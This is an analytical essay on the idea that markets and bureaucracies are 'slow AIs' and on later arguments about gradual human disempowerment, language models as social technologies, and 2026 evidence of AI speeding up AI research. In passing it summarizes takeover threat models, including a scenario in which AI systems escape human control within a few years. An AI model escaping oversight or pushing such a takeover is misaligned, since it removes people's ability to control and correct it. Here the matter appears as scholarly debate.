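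The critics seem right that organizations without AI are not superintelligent. This counts against calling them "slow AIs" to show how capable a superintelligence would be. It does little to weaken Shalizi's argument, since he had called his systems "not even intelligent". It also doesn't affect Alexander's concession that a system can neglect human values even when the people who staff it hold those values.

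### When institutions stop needing people

A company's employees limit it, but they also make it safer. Arbital points out that even tobacco companies consist entirely of humans, who would object to being turned into paperclips. Robert Miles's video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* sets aside companies that use AI, because they would make the comparison recursive. But these are the companies that matter if AI takes over the employees' work. Alexander had imagined the extreme case in his Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* (2016), two years before he answered Chiang. In it, automated companies trade with one another and expand without serving any human purpose.

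In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) turned this worry into a general argument about institutions. They cite Alexander's post but not Shalizi, Chiang or Stross, and they start from a more favourable view of institutions than any of those three. They think economies, states and cultures serve human preferences fairly well today, though not always justly. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. But the institutions also depend on people to do the work, which Kulveit and colleagues think may matter more. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

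In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60% of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. So most of the economy is people making things for other people, who can pay because they work. If AI did the work more cheaply, the money would go elsewhere, and production would eventually shift to serve whoever received it. The change might not look alarming at first. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as automation advances, then collapse before it is complete.

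States depend on people for taxes. Suppose a government has a revenue of 100 and could spend 5 on schools that would raise wages by 10%. If taxes on wages bring in 80 of the 100, the schools bring in another 8 and more than pay for themselves. If AI has taken over most work and wage taxes bring in only 10, the schools add just 1. In general, if *R* is total revenue, *s* the share that comes from wages, *C* the cost of a policy and *g* the fraction by which it raises wages, the policy pays for itself when

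*gsR* > *C*.

With these invented numbers, *s* has to be above one half. By the same arithmetic, a crackdown that cut wages by 10% would have cost the government 8 before automation but only 1 afterwards.

An elected government has reasons other than revenue to build schools. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those reasons are weaker than they look if nothing else supports them. They point to "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Governments also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, and they fear unrest. AI could replace the soldiers and help predict unrest. A government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes or obedience could take away their votes much more easily.

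Norway is an obvious counterexample, since it has a great deal of oil and is one of the most democratic countries. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay tax on their wages. Norway shows that a state can have a large outside income without neglecting its people, but we can't infer from it what happens when their work is no longer needed at all.

People could instead live on shares in the companies that own the AI, or on payments from the state. Kulveit and colleagues answer the first suggestion with an example from Shalizi's own period, borrowed from another writer. The English landed aristocracy owned most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began, but still lost power to entrepreneurs. State payments would make citizens dependent on the government just when it no longer depended on them.

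The argument doesn't require any AI to seek power or disobey. Each system could do what its owner asked while competition pushed companies and governments to hand over more decisions to AI. Institutions may always have been as indifferent to people as Shalizi's phrase "straw dogs" implies, and still have treated many of them tolerably because they needed them. If so, that indifference would become much more dangerous once institutions no longer needed people.

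### Would people resist?

In August 2026 the Czech researcher Petr Jedlička criticized this kind of scenario for leaving out politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, so society slides toward disaster with hardly any opposition. He thinks history makes this unlikely. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize.

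He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese state can control how companies use AI, so events could go differently in each. But Kulveit and colleagues' account of competition implies that a country that weakened its economy or army by keeping people in charge might fall behind one that didn't, and then come under pressure to copy it. It is hard to know how strong that pressure would be. European countries have kept costly welfare states for decades while competing with countries that spend less.

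Jedlička himself proposes a "social singularity", a break in society caused by people expecting a technological singularity. If people believed that machines were about to take over, they might act early enough to redirect or stop their development, and the prediction would then fail because people had believed it. He doesn't claim that they would succeed. He allows that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before a revolt interrupted it, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

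He is right that the scenario needs more politics in it, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and regulation, and why they might fail. His historical examples are less reassuring than he suggests. The Luddites lost, and he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The workers who later won shorter hours and the vote had employers who needed their labour and governments that needed them as soldiers. Strikes also work because employers need labour. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's power comes from, a revolt would have its best chance while most people still had jobs, but many of them might not yet see a reason to join it.

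## From 2023: language models as the newest member of the family

In June 2023 Farrell and Shalizi applied the 2010 argument to large language models, AI systems that learn to predict and produce language from a huge body of text. Their Economist essay, *Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi 2023), starts from an internet joke, a drawing of a shoggoth hiding behind a human mask, with a smiley face at the end of a feeler that pokes out of the mask's mouth. In H. P. Lovecraft's horror novel *At the Mountains of Madness*, shoggoths are shapeless servant-monsters that rebel against their makers. *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell 2023), a longer version of the essay, explains that the monster is the raw model, the mask is the extra training that makes it sound like a person, and the smiley face is a further round of training that discourages offensive or dangerous answers. Many people who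 shared the drawing feared that the thing behind the mask would one day turn on us.

Farrell and Shalizi kept the comparison of language models to shoggoths but left out the monsters' rebellion. They wrote that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries and call them the market system, bureaucracy and electoral democracy (democracy was not on the 2010 list). A language model is vast and alien because it condenses more writing than anyone could read, though people produced that writing. Farrell concluded that models will not rise up in anger, just as markets have not.

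Shalizi's note on the essay, *On Shoggothim* (2023), calls language models "recent and still-minor members" of the family. He adds that models take in the products of human intelligence, but the older systems "actually run on human beings". A market stops when people stop trading, whereas a model runs on computer chips.

This difference helps the other side more than Shalizi's. Under *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence* (2023), a Language Log post about the essay, a commenter called Seth wrote that people who worry about AI imagine something that could exist without humanity, which no market or bureaucracy could. Another commenter replied that the metaphor is meant to reject this fear. It is, but the likeness to markets gives no reason to reject it, because people are afraid of something that can exist without them, and markets can't. Models do still depend on people for text,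 chips and electricity. But if institutions treat people tolerably because they need them, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, a family member that needs people less is a reason for more concern.

### Prices, categories and models

The 2010 post asserted that markets and bureaucracies process information, without saying how. The later essays take the explanation from three social scientists.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that an economy depends on far more practical knowledge than one mind could hold, and that prices let people use this knowledge without having it. In Farrell and Shalizi's example, a firm that makes car batteries doesn't need to know how anyone mines lithium, only what lithium costs. If a flood closes a large mine, the price rises and battery makers everywhere use less lithium, though most never hear about the flood.

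James Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist, described how states do something similar with categories. Officials can't know a village as its inhabitants do, so they replace local knowledge with a few standard facts about each person or field. Those facts are enough for officials to tax and organize people they will never meet. Scott stressed the harm people suffered when rulers forced a society to fit the categories.

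Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, political science and early AI, argued that people can process only a little information, so they rely on outside arrangements to process much of it for them. *Understanding AI as a social technology* (Farrell, 2025) quotes his description of business organizations and bureaucracies as, like markets, "vast distributed computers". This helps explain how the systems can be unintelligent yet never stop calculating, as a parenthesis in the 2010 post describes them. Each person works out a small part of the answer and passes on a short result, and nobody needs to understand the whole.

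Such a result is a coarse-graining, a summary that keeps some features of a complex thing and discards the rest. Mathematically, it is a function *f* that gives the same output for many inputs. If *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*), nobody who sees only the output can tell whether the input was *a* or *b*. This explains the indifference that Shalizi compared to the treatment of straw dogs. If a benefits office decides on the basis of a form, anything the form leaves out can't affect the decision, however kind the clerk is. Coarse-graining doesn't explain the "implacable drive" to expand, since a price, for example, doesn't itself make a market spread.

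Farrell and Shalizi made the academic version of the case in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in Science in March 2025 with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. They argue that a language model does for written culture what prices do for the economy. It reduces a body of text to statistical patterns, which people can then use to produce new text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants. Such a model is a cultural technology because it passes on what other people have learned, as print does. It is also a social technology because, like a market, it systematically organizes relations among people.

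The critic William Cullerne Bown accepted only the first label. He objected that a market produces a single number and an election produces a winner, while a language model can produce almost anything. Farrell replied that bureaucracies produce systems of classification, which people also use in many ways. This is a fair answer for bureaucracies, but it means conceding that language models are less like prices.

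### Wheat in Chicago

Coarse-grainings also make some people richer at the expense of others. Farrell and Shalizi take an example from *Nature's Metropolis*, William Cronon's history of Chicago. In the nineteenth century, the city's merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers across the country, who couldn't inspect it, could order a grade instead of a particular farmer's crop. Honest traders all gained from knowing what they were buying, but the owners of the grain elevators, the storage buildings where farmers sold their crops, gained more.

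Suppose, with invented numbers, that wheat of quality 60 or above sells for $1.00 a bushel and wheat of quality 50 to 59 sells for 90 cents. One farmer brings a bushel of quality 66 and another brings a bushel of quality 54. The elevator owner pays $1.90 for the two, mixes them into two bushels of quality 60, and sells them for $2.00. In general, if the better wheat has quality *h*, the worse has quality *l*, and the grade begins at *q*, the share of better wheat the owner needs is

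*w* = (*q* − *l*)/(*h* − *l*).

The profit on each bushel of the mixture is (1 − *w*) times the difference in price, or 5 cents here. The grade didn't distinguish 66 from 60, so the first farmer got nothing for the difference. The owner, who could still see it, kept the profit.

Farmers felt robbed but found it hard to explain how, because the grades looked technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect this difficulty to be worse with AI. Farmers could at least read the grading rules, but nobody can list what a language model has discarded. They expect the losses to fall mostly on unusual cases, because developers train models to do well on average. When a case fits no rule, an official can rethink the rule, but a model may misclassify the case with great confidence.

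In The Economist, Farrell and Shalizi recommended setting the monsters against one another so that people gain some freedom, for instance by using bureaucracy to limit the market. A good example is Illinois, which took over grain inspection in Chicago in 1871. A left-wing blog post, *Some Monsters Are Bigger Than Others* (2023), replied that the monsters are not evenly matched. It argued that the market has dominated bureaucracy and democracy since the 1970s, by making public offices imitate businesses and teaching voters to behave like customers. If so, language models are more likely to strengthen the market than to restrain it.

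Brad DeLong thought the essay too gloomy. In *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key* (DeLong 2023), he called the crushing of individuals a third of the story, the other two-thirds being that these systems make people collectively much more productive and intelligent. In a reply that Shalizi endorsed, Farrell said that he and Shalizi agreed nobody could do without the systems, even while resisting their encroachments. He added that they mainly wanted to move the debate away from a quarrel between those who expect AI to kill everyone and those who expect it to be wonderful. By 2026 Farrell and Shalizi had adopted DeLong's term "anthology intelligence" for what people become when markets and bureaucracies let them pool their knowledge.

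### From "over" to "still going on"

The Economist essay had said that the singularity "began" at least two centuries ago and gave no end date, a slight change to the chronology. In 2025 Farrell proposed dropping the claim that it was over by 1918. He described a "Slow Singularity" in which mechanized factories, electricity, computers and AI are successive stages of one transformation.

He was responding to two competing forecasts. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others, companies use AI to speed up AI research until the systems escape human control within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming like a separate species. Farrell took the singularity and the monsters from the first and the slow, contested adoption from the second. He later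 added that this was not a halfway position, though he thought it much easier to reach from Narayanan and Kapoor's side. They also see little room in the middle, for reasons they give in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2025).

Dropping the end date removes the objection that industry had hardly reached China by 1918. It also fits Shalizi's image of Hegel's owl, since people still inside a transformation are likely to misunderstand it. And it helps explain why new technology spreads slowly, since people have to reorganize their work and fight over who benefits.

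But the revision also weakened the post's case against a future singularity. In 2010 Shalizi could call the future singularity a mirage because the real one was finished. If the transformation is still under way, its largest part may be ahead. Farrell still wanted people to turn from fear of a singularity in the near future to the one in the near past, but a singularity that is still under way belongs to both. The revised thesis is also harder to refute. If Good's self-improving machine appeared next year, Farrell could call it the latest stage of the same transformation, so the thesis no longer gives any reason to doubt that the machine will appear.

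In May 2026 Farrell and Shalizi cited the 2010 post again and described AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution". They called it a scandal that Vinge's dream of the 1990s still shapes the debate. The magazine Compact responded to their paper *AI as Social Technology* with *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* (2026). It agreed with most of this but complained that they hadn't explained why the dream won, since three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence kept humans involved. Drawing on Marx by way of the philosopher Georg Lukács, it argued that relations among people under capitalism come to look like independent things with a will of their own, which made the route with the most independent machines the most appealing.

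Like Chiang's diagnosis of displaced fear, this may explain why people believe something without showing whether they are right. A simpler explanation is that computer programs have improved much faster than brain implants or human biology.

### Agents in the making?

Farrell and Shalizi also wrote that seeing large models as "self-motivated agents in the making" is a "category error". If they are right, a language model, like a library catalogue, is not the kind of thing that can become an agent, so it makes no sense to ask when it will.

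According to the Science article, agents perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues conceded that some future AI might do all this, but said that making language models bigger would not produce such an AI.

Since then companies have built systems around language models that do at least some of these things. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. That length doubled every four months in METR's original data, and an update with much longer tasks found some abilities still improving exponentially, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,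 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. To finish a long programming task, a model has to try something, see that it failed and try something else, so retrieving a summary of what others wrote isn't enough.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this ability on AI research itself. They gave each model eight research problems, such as choosing training data, and let it design experiments while a second, fixed AI system wrote the code. The model used each result to choose the next experiment, with a limit of 40 hours on one high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each problem set the standard. A model that reached a given score in half the expert's time counted as twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient,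 with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the final results has doubled about every 14.6 months.

These results matter here because Shalizi's checklist left out self-improvement, and choosing experiments is a large part of designing an AI. As an illustration, Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model. This raised the probability that better choice of experiments would be enough by itself to produce a singularity from 51% to 88%. They noted that this assumes the trend continues and that their tasks resemble real research at the leading companies.

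There is some evidence that progress has sped up at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's estimate that the company is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on *AI 2027*, estimate that this is five months ahead of that scenario. Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and the hidden evidence was often open to several interpretations.

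Farrell and Shalizi could reply that models do well only where a computer can check the answer. Jaffe and Sherburn used problems fixed in advance that are easy to check and give quick feedback, so they didn't test whether a model can find a question worth asking. METR came closer to testing that when it asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's measurements with what OpenAI and Google reported about AI use on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

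So the last item on the Science article's list, setting new goals, is still mostly missing. But Good's loop doesn't require it. A company can supply the goal of building a better model, and a system that pursues this goal well enough will improve its successor whether or not it has motives of its own. The qualifier "self-motivated" therefore makes the claim easier to defend but less useful. Language models may not be self-motivated, but they could still bring about the event that Farrell and Shalizi call a myth.

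The comparison with a summary has also weakened. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt math and programming problems and rewarding the attempts that work. These models learn from whether their programs ran, information that no human author put into a text. "Category error" was a reasonable description of a system that only predicted the next word, but it is too strong for the systems of 2026.

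### Productivity and institutions

The economic evidence fits Farrell and Shalizi's view better. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building and equipping data centres has raised US output by only about 0.3%. Spending on them has risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of output, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment. He left out any gains from using AI at work, because he found the signs of them "debatable and not large". Similarly, four economists at the Federal Reserve found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues 2026) that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity probably has older causes.

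One would expect small gains if AI resembles electricity, which factories took decades to use well. But small gains are weak evidence about whether a model is an agent, because a very capable agent would also add little to national output if most firms hadn't yet found a use for it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, attribute the delay to institutions. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations change more slowly and will set the pace of its effects. If AI designs a new drug in a week, the clinical trials still take years. They ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe, rather than treating the delay as a reason to relax. They also take self-improving AI seriously, but point to a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had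 AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

Farrell and Shalizi add a reason why better AI wouldn't simply replace a bureaucracy. Officials often have to choose between aims that have no common measure. During the Depression, the US government's Work Projects Administration had to balance stimulating the economy against giving immediate help to the unemployed. An optimizer can find the best way to reach a target, but someone first has to decide how much each aim counts, and people disagree about that because they stand to gain or lose from the decision. A government could let an AI system decide, but the disagreement would continue, probably as a fight over who instructs the system.

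This argument is convincing for governments and for any change that needs the consent of many people. It applies much less to research inside an AI company, where the aims are easier to measure, few outsiders have to agree, and the company can try a new model on its own work long before a hospital or a ministry decides whether to buy it.
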